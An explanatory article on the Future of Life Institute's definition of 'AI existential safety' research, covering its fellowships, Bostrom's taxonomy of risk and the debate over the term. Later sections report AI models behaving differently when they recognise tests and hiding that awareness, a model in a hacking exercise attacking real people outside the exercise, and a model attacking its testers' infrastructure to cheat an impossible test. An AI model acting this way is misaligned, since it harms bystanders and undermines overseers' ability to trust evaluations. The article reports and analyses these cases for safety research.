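# The Future of Life Institute's Definition of "AI Existential Safety" Research

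## The institute, its fellowships and the term "existential safety"

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit organisation, founded in 2014, that tries to reduce the largest risks from powerful technologies. In 2021 it began funding PhD students and postdoctoral researchers to work on "AI existential safety", and it published a definition of such research, about a page long. The definition covers two kinds of work. The first is analysis of the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and of which research would make one less likely. The second is technical research that could, if it succeeded, help reduce the risk to extremely low levels. FLI gives examples of each and lists some work that does not automatically count, such as keeping self-driving cars from colliding or making AI systems generally more competent.

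FLI needed a definition like this because the term "AI safety" had become too broad to identify the research it wanted to fund. In the ordinary sense, the term covers both an engineer who keeps autonomous vehicles on the road and a theorist who worries that a future system will wipe out humanity, and FLI wanted to fund the theorist. It also expected some applicants to bend their proposals to fit. In its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), an earlier call for proposals, FLI answered an imagined researcher who hoped to repackage a mainstream AI programme. It called this "fishing for money" and said it would neither fund such proposals nor renew one it had funded by mistake.

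### The 2021 programme

The fellowships were part of a multi-year, $25 million grants programme that FLI announced for reducing existential risk. FLI credited the money to Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency pioneer, and the Shiba Inu community, a decentralised group with hundreds of thousands of members who promote a cryptocurrency token of the same name. Besides AI, the programme was concerned with events that could raise the risk by damaging cooperation between countries, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and an arms race in autonomous weapons. Projects would be funded through "Shiba Inu Grants" and people through "Buterin Fellowships", which FLI thought might eventually include summer programmes for high-school students.

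The terms are generous by academic standards. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Technical PhD Fellowships* page, a PhD fellow gets tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension, and a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada. FLI's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* pay $80,000 a year. Both include a $10,000 fund for research costs such as travel and computing. The PhD stipend alone comes to $200,000 per student over five years, which is a fair reason to agree beforehand on what the student should work on. The *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, lists the same stipends for the first round, so FLI has not raised them since. FLI took no applications in the autumn of 2026, saying that it wanted to reassess the programme.

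Gilgallon (2021) wrote in the *FLI October 2021 Newsletter* that FLI set no geographic limits on fellowship applicants or their host universities, and invited AI researchers to join a public list, the AI Existential Safety Community. According to the Berkeley notice, the first PhD fellowships were for people starting in 2022 and closed to existing students, but FLI soon let in existing students who would otherwise have no funding for this kind of work. Postdoctoral applicants also need a mentor, typically a professor, who commits in writing to support their existential safety research, according to Harvard FAS's *Future of Life Institute*, a funding notice for that university's researchers.

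FLI had funded AI research twice before, selecting for benefit to society in 2015 and for a type of technology in 2018, whereas its 2021 definition selects for a type of disaster. FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) asked for work on making AI "robust and beneficial". This included liability law, privacy under surveillance, labour-market forecasts and summer schools as well as computer science, but FLI gave priority to research that would still matter once AI became far more capable. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that 37 teams, out of nearly 300 applicants, shared about $7 million. The 2018 call was limited to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform humans on all cognitive tasks, because FLI said the field had grown and much of the growth had gone to short-term problems. Proposals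 had either to deal with AGI directly or to explain why the work was a necessary stepping stone to safe AGI. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists ten grants. Both calls excluded research whose aim was to make AI more capable.

### What makes a risk existential

The phrase FLI used for that type of disaster was nearly twenty years old. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks into six categories by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity. A risk is "endurable" if the people affected can recover or cope, and "terminal" if the outcome kills them or cripples them irreversibly. Car theft is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal. Bostrom defined them as risks whose bad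 outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Whether a catastrophe counts as existential depends on whether humanity could recover, not on how much suffering it causes. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade as endurable, though he called both extremely horrible. He did not count a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as existential either. This severe standard explains how FLI can say that work on racial bias in software that predicts reoffending is valuable and still leave it outside the fellowship.

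The standard covers more than extinction. Bostrom named four classes of existential disaster. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop into the more advanced condition he called posthumanity. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arrives but realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses the things we value. Two people who agree on all the facts can agree that a bang has happened but disagree about whether a crunch has, because someone who sees no loss in humanity staying roughly as it is will not think its potential has been curtailed.

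FLI kept Bostrom's phrase "permanently and drastically" and changed the rest slightly. Its definition refers to "humanity's potential" instead of that of "Earth-originating intelligent life", and it treats extinction as an example of lost potential instead of giving it a separate clause. The change from intelligent life to humanity could matter if machines replaced humans and then built a flourishing civilisation of their own. FLI's definition would almost certainly count this as a catastrophe, while Bostrom's, read literally, might not, since intelligent life from Earth would carry on.

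AXRP, a research podcast launched in December 2020 and hosted by Daniel Filan, uses the same phrase, describing an existential catastrophe as "permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's future potential". The page for the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode about the grants names Filan as a member of the institute's two-person grants team. But Bostrom's paper has been in print since 2002, so the similar wording doesn't indicate who drafted FLI's text.

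Two more of Bostrom's points help explain why a charity would pay for such work. Nobody can learn to manage existential risks by trial and error, because a single failure would leave no chance to apply the lesson. Reducing these risks is also a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they paid, so markets will tend to supply too little of it. Bostrom also held that a risk can be existential relative to what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counted it as an existential risk because nobody could yet rule it out. On this view, a researcher need not prove that AI could destroy humanity before studying how it might.

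### Why "existential safety" and not "AI safety" or "alignment"

Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do, or succeed in doing, what a person or institution wants. Interpretability is research that explains a system's behaviour by studying its internal workings. Capabilities are what a system can do, as distinct from how safely it does it.

The vagueness of "AI safety" was partly deliberate. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, the AI researcher David Krueger recalled that people worried about extinction took up the phrase around 2015 and broadened it to cover things like keeping cars from crashing, which he saw as an effort to make their concern legitimate. This partly worked, but the phrase no longer referred specifically to extinction risk. By Krueger's account, "AI existential safety" caught on as a way to counter that loss of meaning.

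Krueger and Andrew Critch wrote the report that set out the term at length, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020). It was published that June, when Critch was at the Berkeley centre and Krueger was at Mila in Montréal. They knew of no other technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. Theirs considered how each of 29 research directions might reduce the risk of human extinction, and what harm each might do. On the web page for *ARCHES*, Critch wrote that he hoped existential safety would become a "less-ambiguously-defined area of positive interest".

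Critch and Krueger held that the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to pose existential risks. Those systems did raise safety problems, and a solution to one of these could help with existential safety if it generalised to much more powerful systems. If it didn't generalise, it could do harm by giving people a false sense of security. They also held that problems few people would classify as safety, such as fairness and accountability, might become existential once AI had enough influence over the world. By this reasoning, the subject of a crash-avoidance method for cars doesn't settle whether it contributes to existential safety, which depends on whether the method generalises. FLI's later rule for excluded topics follows much the same logic.

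Later in 2020 Critch made his case about terminology on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in the episode *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), a blog post prompted by the episode, quotes it at length. Critch said that people who feared extinction had used "AI safety" as a euphemism, because before 2018 it was hard to talk about negative outcomes at all. As a result, he kept hearing people say that self-driving car navigation "is not really AI safety", which makes no sense to anyone who takes the words literally.

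His fullest definitions came that November. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten fields of research for their usefulness, and began by separating the terms:

- AI safety is getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size, in cars as much as in superintelligent machines.
- AI alignment is getting a system to try to do, or to succeed in doing, what a person or institution wants.
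- AI existential safety is preventing AI from creating risks "comparable to or greater than human extinction in terms of their moral significance".

Critch noted that the last of these is somewhat broader than the definition in ARCHES, and closer to Bostrom's. ARCHES had deliberately kept to extinction, because extinction is concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it is bad. In the podcast, Critch illustrated what the narrow version avoids with an example in which many AI systems serve many people, some of whom get rich very fast while others get poor. One can ask whether those systems led to human extinction without having a long argument about whether they are "aligned" with humanity. FLI's definition follows the broader usage, so it raises the difficult question of what humanity's potential is worth. In practice this may not matter much, since most of the research would bear on extinction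 anyway. The broad version has also lasted in academic writing. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, adopts Critch's November wording almost unchanged.

The distinction between safety and existential safety is mostly about using words clearly. Existential safety is a special case of safety, and Critch granted that a broad label helps build coalitions, but he thought it a mistake to declare that "AI safety" always means existential safety. His argument about alignment is more substantial. According to Krueger, in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, people invented the word "alignment" to pick out the hard technical problem within existential safety, so many unsurprisingly came to use the two terms as synonyms. The 2020 blog post acknowledges its writer's own unexamined assumption that solving alignment would prevent an existential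 catastrophe.

Critch denied this. He argued that alignment research usually concerns one AI system serving one person, and that a world full of well-aligned systems could still destroy itself, just as drivers whose cars do what they want still pollute the air everyone breathes. He also argued that companies have commercial reasons to solve alignment, because they cannot sell a powerful system that will not do what customers want. Once they solve it, he said, such systems spread through the economy, leaving little time to work out how they will affect one another.

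The best-known reply came from Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, in the comments under Critch's post. Christiano wrote that it seems plausible that AI systems will end up trying to do things nobody wants, and that this will be very bad if the systems are much more competent than people. He argued that giving developers better control over what their systems try to do directly reduces that danger. He added that firms, markets and democracies already coordinate people with conflicting interests, and could continue to do so with the help of aligned AI. Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful agent does not by itself make society better at surviving and might speed up its ruin. He thought an existential failure was more likely to come from such societal problems than from individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators.

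Christiano and Critch disagreed mainly about whether existing institutions could cope. Christiano's argument is hard to fault within its scope, and Critch did not show in his reply that alignment work is useless. He did establish that whether research helps alignment and whether it reduces existential risk are separate questions, and a funder has to choose which one to ask.

FLI's announcement of the $25 million programme promised a postdoctoral fellowship "for AI Safety". By 23 September 2021, when the Center for Human-Compatible AI shared the call for applications, the subject had become "AI existential safety". FLI asked about existential risk and did not use the word "alignment" in its definition, which left room for applicants who agreed with Christiano and for those who agreed with Critch.

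## The two kinds of research the definition counts

FLI has hardly changed the two core clauses of its definition, on analytic and technical research, since it opened the fellowships in autumn 2021. Chen (2022) repeated them word for word when announcing the next round in *The Vitalik Buterin Fellowship in AI Existential Safety is open for applications!*. They also appear in FLI's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition*, a PDF it filed in March 2023, and on its 2026 fellowship pages for PhD students and postdocs.

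The PDF also gives seven examples, two of analytic research and five of risk-reducing technical research, and the 2026 pages repeat them all. The examples probably date from 2021 as well, because the Center for Human-Compatible AI's notice that September linked to a "more precise specification" on FLI's grants site. FLI has since replaced the numbers in the list with bullets, but one example still refers to "point 1".

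In FLI's October 2021 newsletter, Gilgallon summarized the definition as covering research on "the ways in which" AI could cause an existential catastrophe and research that "serves to reduce this risk". Almost anyone in AI safety could accept this summary. The full text is harder to satisfy because FLI wants research to analyze the *most probable* ways and to reduce the risk to *extremely low* levels.

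### Analysing how AI could cause a catastrophe

Analytic research studies how AI would be most likely to cause an existential catastrophe and which types of research could minimise the risk. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of expert interviews from 2024, asked much the same questions, so people in the field evidently didn't regard them as settled.

"Most probable" is a comparison. The most likely route to catastrophe can still be very unlikely, so an applicant needn't believe that AI will probably destroy humanity. The phrase rules out studying a scenario merely because it is conceivable or makes a tidy mathematical model. The applicant has to give some reason to think it is more likely than the alternatives. Since there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count, that reason will have to be an argument about how the disaster would happen, and careful people may well disagree about it.

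ARCHES, the 2020 report by Critch and Krueger, is a borderline case. It lists five ways a dangerous system might come into use: developers might fail to coordinate, fail to see how powerful the system is, fail to see that it is misaligned, release it involuntarily, or release it on purpose. It adds four social conditions that could make matters worse, including races between developers and "human enfeeblement", where people lose abilities by leaving too much to machines. But Critch and Krueger explicitly declined to predict that any of this would happen, or to rank their 29 research directions. On a strict reading of the definition, a list without probabilities is not an analysis of the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. FLI would very likely still accept ARCHES, since it fits the first of FLI's examples almost exactly.

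That example covers setting out a group of technical problems and arguing that solving them would reduce existential risk, "or arguing that existing such sets are misguided". The last part is unusual for a funder, since it means a student could spend five years arguing that the field is working on the wrong things and FLI would count the work as existential safety research.

Critch's November 2020 post is a good model of such criticism. He rated preference learning (teaching machines what people want) one out of ten for its helpfulness to existential safety. He thought it would most likely be used to model consumers just well enough to sell them products and get them to click on advertisements. He also judged alignment research generally unhelpful. He posted this on a forum for alignment researchers, admitting to "some trepidation" and apologising to anyone he had offended.

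There is a practical case for funding critics of existing research agendas. If an agenda is misguided, the technical work done under it may be wasted or even harmful, and a critic costs no more than any other PhD student. FLI did not make clear how far the criticism can go. Showing that a popular disaster scenario is improbable clearly qualifies, because it helps establish which scenarios are most probable. A person who argues that AI poses no existential risk at all is also arguing that the existing agendas are misguided, but it would be odd to describe that person as planning a career in existential safety.

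FLI's other example of analytic research is to both concretely specify properties of AI systems that make them significantly more or less likely to cause an existential catastrophe and provide ways to measure those properties. In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger specified a property they called prepotence. Roughly, a system is prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and humanity could not stop the transformation. They thought a system could pose an existential risk without being superintelligent or even as intelligent as a person. Prepotence is a useful concept, but it is hard to measure because nobody can safely deploy a system to find out whether humanity can stop it.

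"Evaluation awareness", a model's ability to tell a test from real use, comes closer to meeting both halves of the requirement. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 language models. They showed each model a transcript and asked it up to five questions about whether the conversation came from a test or real use. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. They then calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. On a collection of 746 transcripts, the models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest of each company's closed models did best.

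Such measurements are easy to get wrong. Li and colleagues found that about 11% of the variation in scores for real-use transcripts depended on which model had produced the transcript, when ideally none should. They also found that questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another, so they chose a separate set of questions for each model.

A good measurement would still satisfy only half of FLI's example, because the researcher must also argue that the property makes a catastrophe significantly more likely. That argument is indirect here but quite strong, because a dangerous system that can recognise safety tests might pass them all.

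### Technical work that could bring the risk down

FLI's clause on technical research is strict about what the research would achieve if it succeeded, but lenient about how likely it is to succeed. The research only has to be work that "could, if successful" help humanity in the required way, so a long shot can count. Whether a particular long shot deserves funding is a separate question. In its 2018 call, FLI judged proposals on both how "topical" they were and how much impact they might have, and the 2021 definition serves as the test of whether a proposal is topical.

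The strict condition is that the goal must be existential risk at "extremely low levels". Critch explains why a moderate reduction may not be worth much. Suppose an AI operation happens a million times, a modest number for a technology in worldwide use, and any one instance could set off a catastrophe. For a 55% chance of getting through all million safely, each instance would have to be about 99.99994% safe. If each were 99.9999% safe, the chance would fall to about 37%. These figures treat the instances as independent, which real ones would not quite be. A technique that halves how often today's systems misbehave would be welcome, but it fits FLI's clause only if it could become part of something far more reliable.

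FLI softened this by asking only that the research "assist" in reaching those levels, so no single thesis has to make AI safe. The applicant should be able to describe a world in which the risk is extremely low and say how the thesis helped bring it about. The definition covers risk from "highly impactful AI technology", which is broader than artificial general intelligence, the focus to which FLI had limited its 2018 call.

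Interpretability and verification come first among the five examples. Verification means proving or systematically checking that a system meets a stated requirement. Whether either method counts depends on its use. FLI includes them only "to the extent that" they help people analyse whether a system's future behaviour, possibly in a different range of situations, could cause existential catastrophes.

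A student might want to find out whether a language model internally represents that it is being tested. She could give it one batch of prompts from tests and another from real use, record the numbers it computes at each layer, and train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell the two batches apart. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that such probes worked on all six models tested, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applies probes to 15 models of very different sizes and finds that evaluation awareness increases with size.

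In the version that meets the definition, the student wants to know whether the model behaves well in safety tests *because* it recognises them as tests. She strengthens or weakens the internal signal and checks whether the model starts deceiving its operators. If it does, its good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of how it will behave when it runs a company's servers, and she has learned something about whether its future behaviour could be catastrophic. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which changing such signals altered safety-relevant behaviour.

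She also has a good reason to look inside the model instead of asking it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that asking a model whether it thinks it is in a test may itself make it suspect one. She cannot rely on the model to volunteer the information either. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

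In the version that fails, the same student uses the same probe on the same model, but she wants to help a software company understand why its chatbot gives stiff answers to customers whose questions look like exam questions, so that the company can fix the problem and release the product sooner. Her work could be an excellent interpretability thesis, but it would not help anyone judge whether the model might one day cause a catastrophe. It therefore falls outside the example, and FLI would count it only if she had a further plan for applying it to existential risk.

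Critch gave interpretability eight out of ten for helpfulness, tied with accountability for the highest score among his ten fields. But he expected many companies to find it crucial for developing products, and he warned that he might lose enthusiasm if all the work came to serve commercial or military aims.

Most real projects will fall between the two versions, and FLI's wording gives little guidance on them. "To the extent that" is a matter of degree, but an applicant either gets a fellowship or doesn't. A thesis might have three chapters improving probes in general and a fourth applying them to deception. FLI set no threshold, so someone has to decide whether one chapter in four is enough. Applicants will be tempted to add a paragraph about catastrophe to an otherwise unchanged proposal, and how strictly the qualifier is applied depends on who reads the proposal.

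FLI put the same qualifier on formalisms, which are mathematical frameworks for describing advanced AI systems precisely and proving things about them. Formalisms count to the extent that this analysis is relevant to predicting and mitigating existential catastrophes. Critch had made a similar distinction within "agent foundations", the study of basic definitions and theorems about agents and how they decide. He scored the field three out of ten for helpfulness but eight for educational value. He thought contributions aimed at real ethical problems could be extremely helpful, but arbitrary contributions were not necessarily helpful, because a very good theory of human decisions might also help advertisers control public opinion.

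The example about objectives needs no qualifier, since FLI wrote the purpose into it. It covers research to ensure that AI systems' objectives give them no incentive for existentially risky behaviour, "such as deceiving human overseers or amassing large amounts of resources". The worry is that both are useful for almost any goal. A system told to maximise a factory's output will generally do better with more money and computing power, and better still if nobody interrupts it. FLI's requirement is fairly modest, because an objective that gave the system no reason to deceive anyone or accumulate resources would meet it, even if it captured very little of what people value.

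FLI's cybersecurity example is work on threats to "the integrity of advanced AI technology", so the AI is what is being protected. If attackers can quietly alter a system that runs a power grid, it hardly matters how carefully its designers chose its objectives. Security specialists usually use "integrity" to mean protection from tampering and "confidentiality" to mean protection from theft. In that sense, FLI's example would not quite cover keeping a dangerous model from being copied. But it is only an example, and work to prevent such copying would still meet the general clause, because a stolen model running without its safeguards is a clear enough existential concern.

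The final example is the most open-ended. FLI counts solving any problem that analytic research has identified as important, and building benchmarks (standard tests) that make such problems easier for the AI community to work on. This connects the two kinds of research, because once someone makes a good case that a new problem matters for existential risk, technical work on it qualifies without FLI having to revise its list. EvalDetectBench would fit, because other researchers can run it on new models and tests even if they have no particular interest in human extinction. The weakness is that FLI did not say who has to identify a problem as important, or how convincingly, so an applicant could write the analysis and then propose to solve the problem it identifies.

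### How the examples have aged

The interpretability example has held up best. Its phrase "potentially different distribution of situations" refers to an old problem in machine learning, that a system which works on the cases its developers gave it may fail on others, as a self-driving car trained in sunshine may fail in snow. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, makes this problem worse. A test may look just like real use to the people running it, but if the model can detect the difference and acts on it, they won't learn much about its behavior in real use from running many more tests of the same kind.

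The most recent models do seem to act on their awareness of being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reviews figures that the AI company Anthropic published for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had used interpretability tools to look for signs that the model thought it was being tested and that this affected what it did. The tools linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour audits, compared with 32% for Opus 5, an earlier model. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even whether it got better or worse. This gap matters because *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that, in open models, recognising a test and behaving differently in one do not always go together. Test results are weaker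 evidence than they used to be, but nobody yet knows how much weaker.

An incident in July 2026 exposed the opposite mistake. The UK AI Security Institute gave another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

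Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the exercise in simulation to find out why the model had tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test. It had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with something the victims rely on. In the re-creations, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The investigators found similar results in models from other companies.

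People can go wrong by trusting good behaviour in a test or by dismissing bad behaviour because the model thought it was only a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. FLI's wording covers both mistakes, since both concern what a model will do in a different situation. That is impressive for a text of this age, although FLI almost certainly did not have such cases in mind.

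The definition's example about objectives now has real cases. The UK AI Security Institute describes a hacking test that was impossible to solve because staff had misconfigured it. The model kept trying to cheat, and even ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing infrastructure. It did no damage, but this is a small instance of an objective (pass the test) giving a system a reason to target its overseers' equipment. The cybersecurity example now looks a little lopsided, because it covers protecting AI from attackers, while in both of these incidents the AI was the attacker. Research on attacks by AI would still count, but under the example about objectives or as analytic research.

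### What the list leaves out

None of the five technical examples is about governance, meaning the laws, treaties and institutions that might reduce the risk. Some political science would fit the analytic clause. A study of how competition between two countries might lead to catastrophe would fit because it analyzes how AI could cause one, and Critch and Krueger included races between developers on their own list. An argument that research on treaties would reduce the risk more than research on algorithms would also fit. Designing a treaty is harder to fit in, because it is neither an analysis of the danger nor technical research in the usual sense.

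Technical work that makes governance possible fits much better. Critch thought the most important thing a computer scientist could do for existential safety was to anticipate what governments and the public would demand of AI over the next 10 to 30 years, and start publishing ways to meet those demands. A company can easily claim that a proposed rule is impossible to follow if the necessary method is ten years of research away, but that claim is harder to defend if the method already exists. Research on how inspectors could check what a company has trained would therefore count, even though its only purpose is to make a law enforceable.

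FLI seems to have meant governance research to go elsewhere. In June 2021, it announced academic grants and fellowships in three areas, including policy, but described the planned AI safety fellowship as one for computer science postdocs. The only comment on *AI Existential Safety Fellowships*, mmfli's online forum post advertising the 2023 round, was an unanswered question about whether people outside computer science and engineering could apply.

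The Future of Life Institute's *Grantmaking work* page now calls the programme "Technical AI Existential Safety" and lists a separate fellowship, started in 2024, for AI governance between the United States and China. The *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships* have their own description of eligible research, which includes studying whether lessons from nuclear cooperation apply to AI. This description does not require the risk to be existential, so the criteria are looser for governance students than for computer scientists, although both receive the same stipend.

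The examples also leave out misuse, apart from the attackers in the cybersecurity one, but this omission matters little. FLI wrote of catastrophes that "AI technology" could cause, which would include a pandemic that a group used AI to design. Whether research on misuse qualifies depends on the scale of the harm. Research on stopping models from helping to make a pandemic pathogen could qualify, while research on stopping them from writing fraudulent emails would need an argument that the method extends to much worse harms.

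AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems can be harmed and what people would owe them if so, is the hardest of the three to fit into the definition. The subject is no longer eccentric. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the report that Anthropic published with its new models, left the section on model welfare until last because it contained few surprises. But FLI defined a catastrophe by the loss of humanity's potential, so the suffering of machines, however great, does not count in itself. A researcher could still argue that mistreating AI systems would make them dangerous to people, and would then be studying a route to catastrophe. Bostrom's older wording, which was not limited to humanity, would have left more room for research on AI welfare.

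## Research on present-day harms, and the condition on which it counts

After its examples of qualifying research, FLI listed two kinds of work that do "not automatically count". One is making AI systems more competent in general. The other is "the mitigation of non-existential catastrophes", for which FLI's examples are ensuring that autonomous vehicles avoid collisions and that recidivism prediction systems do not discriminate by race.

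Some American courts use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and judges may consider the estimate when they decide whom to release. If the software overestimates the danger from black defendants, people who should have been released stay in jail. That is a serious injustice, and a self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian can kill someone. But humanity can recover from both harms, so neither is existential in the sense FLI took from Bostrom.

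Non-existential catastrophes can be far worse than FLI's examples, such as a car crash. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be among the worst events in history, but humanity would very probably recover from it. FLI's definition therefore excludes research that could prevent such a pandemic but nothing worse, just as it excludes research on crashes. In practice, a student working on such pandemics would have little trouble qualifying, since whatever stops one would probably help against a deadlier one. Still, anyone who judges the definition by the crash example will underestimate how much it excludes.

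In the 2023 PDF from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the entry ends with the two examples. On its 2026 fellowship pages, FLI adds a sentence to say that it believes this kind of work is valuable but "simply outside the scope of this fellowship". FLI did not add similar praise to the entry on making AI more competent. The new sentence fits a little awkwardly with the old text, because "simply outside the scope" is unconditional, whereas FLI introduces the whole list by saying that such work can count if it meets a condition. The conditional reading must be right, because otherwise the condition would have no purpose.

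### The plan condition

Work on excluded topics counts if it is part of a "coherent plan for generalizing and applying them to minimize existential risk". This is close to Critch and Krueger's test in ARCHES of whether a solution would carry over to much more powerful systems.

FLI wants a research plan to cover both how the work would generalise and how it would apply to making a catastrophe less likely, because a project can do one without the other. A better way to make image-recognition software handle blurred pictures might generalise to many AI systems, but that doesn't explain how it would make a catastrophe less likely. A student might also know which dangerous system she wants to make safe, but have a method that works only on cars with a particular sensor.

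The condition is fairly generous in other respects. The research has to be *part of* a plan, so a thesis could be the first step in work that takes other people decades. "Coherent" means that the plan's steps fit together, even if the plan is unlikely to succeed. FLI did not say that applicants must invent the plan themselves, so they could presumably borrow one. ARCHES would be a good source because it lists many research directions.

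### Putting a fairness thesis through the condition

Suppose a student wants to find out whether a court's recidivism model discriminates by race. The court doesn't tell the model a defendant's race, but it does provide a postcode, an age at first arrest and a family history, from which race may be fairly easy to infer. Comparing black and white defendants' scores won't settle the question, because a difference can have several causes. So she develops a method for looking inside the model to check whether it computes something equivalent to race before producing a score.

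If she stops there and the court repairs its software, her thesis doesn't meet FLI's condition, even if it keeps many people out of jail. To meet it, she first has to explain what generalises from her work. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) mention two problems that may be impossible to settle by watching a system's behaviour: deception, and discrimination that depends on how an algorithm reaches its answer. She could argue that her method addresses both, because it detects when a system relies on information that its operators don't want it to use. That information is a defendant's race in the court software, but for a much more advanced system it might be whether it is being observed.

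She then has to deal with large differences between the two systems. The court model is small and produces a single number, and there is no reason to expect it to hide anything. She can also check her method's results against each defendant's recorded race, but no record exists of whether a language model intends to deceive someone. If the method depends on such records, it may not generalise at all.

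The plan also needs someone to use the method. The researcher might propose that government testers run it on new models before release, and that a company hold back any model that fails. The link to catastrophe is easy to show, since FLI gives deceiving human overseers as an example of existentially risky behaviour.

A sceptical reviewer would ask why she wants to start with court software if she is worried about language models. A good answer is that she can train one model to use race and another that cannot, and see whether her method tells them apart. She can then test the method where she knows the answer before trying it on systems where nobody does. Without some reason like this, the proposal would look like the "fishing for money" that FLI warned against in its 2018 call.

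She would probably qualify with such a reason. FLI lists papers on political bias and content moderation among the results of its PhD fellowships, so it doesn't seem to object to fellows studying present-day subjects.

### What most safety researchers work on

The line FLI draws would be hard to defend as a description of AI safety as a whole. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined what the peer-reviewed literature on safety is about. In November 2023 they searched two large indexes of academic papers, Web of Science and Scopus. Each paper had to mention AI or machine learning, contain a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and include a term connected with designing, deploying, operating or retiring a system. The search returned 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works. After screening titles and abstracts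 and reading the full texts, they kept 383.

They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, where a system fails because its data are messy or unusual. Next came lack of monitoring, followed by misspecified systems, weak control over what a system does, agents that explore unsafely while learning, deliberate attacks, and conditions that change over time. They put the few papers that directly discuss existential risk in the rarest type, "undesirable behavior".

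Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that equating AI safety with existential risk is a mistake. They think it may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about the field, and create resistance to safety measures among people who don't believe predictions of existential catastrophe.

The method probably exaggerates the imbalance. A search for "robust" is bound to find many papers about noisy data, because statisticians use the word largely to mean coping with noise. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that they missed many preprints and all the online forums where a good deal of existential safety work appears. They did not search for "fair" or "bias" either, so their counts reveal little about research like the recidivism example. But a better search would almost certainly still show that most AI safety research concerns everyday failures of ordinary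 systems.

This does little to undermine FLI's definition, because FLI defined only "AI existential safety" and left the broader term "AI safety" for others to use. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also say that existential risks remain an important subject.

Their rules for choosing papers are similar to FLI's. They excluded any paper whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI, and any paper that was specific to one narrow application and offered no broader insight. A paper that only improved the brakes on one model of car would fail both tests. FLI also requires that the broader insight help prevent an existential catastrophe.

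### Small harms that add up

A different objection is that nobody can reliably separate present-day harms from existential ones. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the "decisive" hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligent machine. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this with climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor add up to a significant total.

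Her illustration is set in 2040. Forged videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and governments watch their citizens constantly. AI systems also enable discriminatory profiling, so software like the recidivism predictor is part of the scenario. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it hard to restore order. Governments preoccupied with their own crises cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

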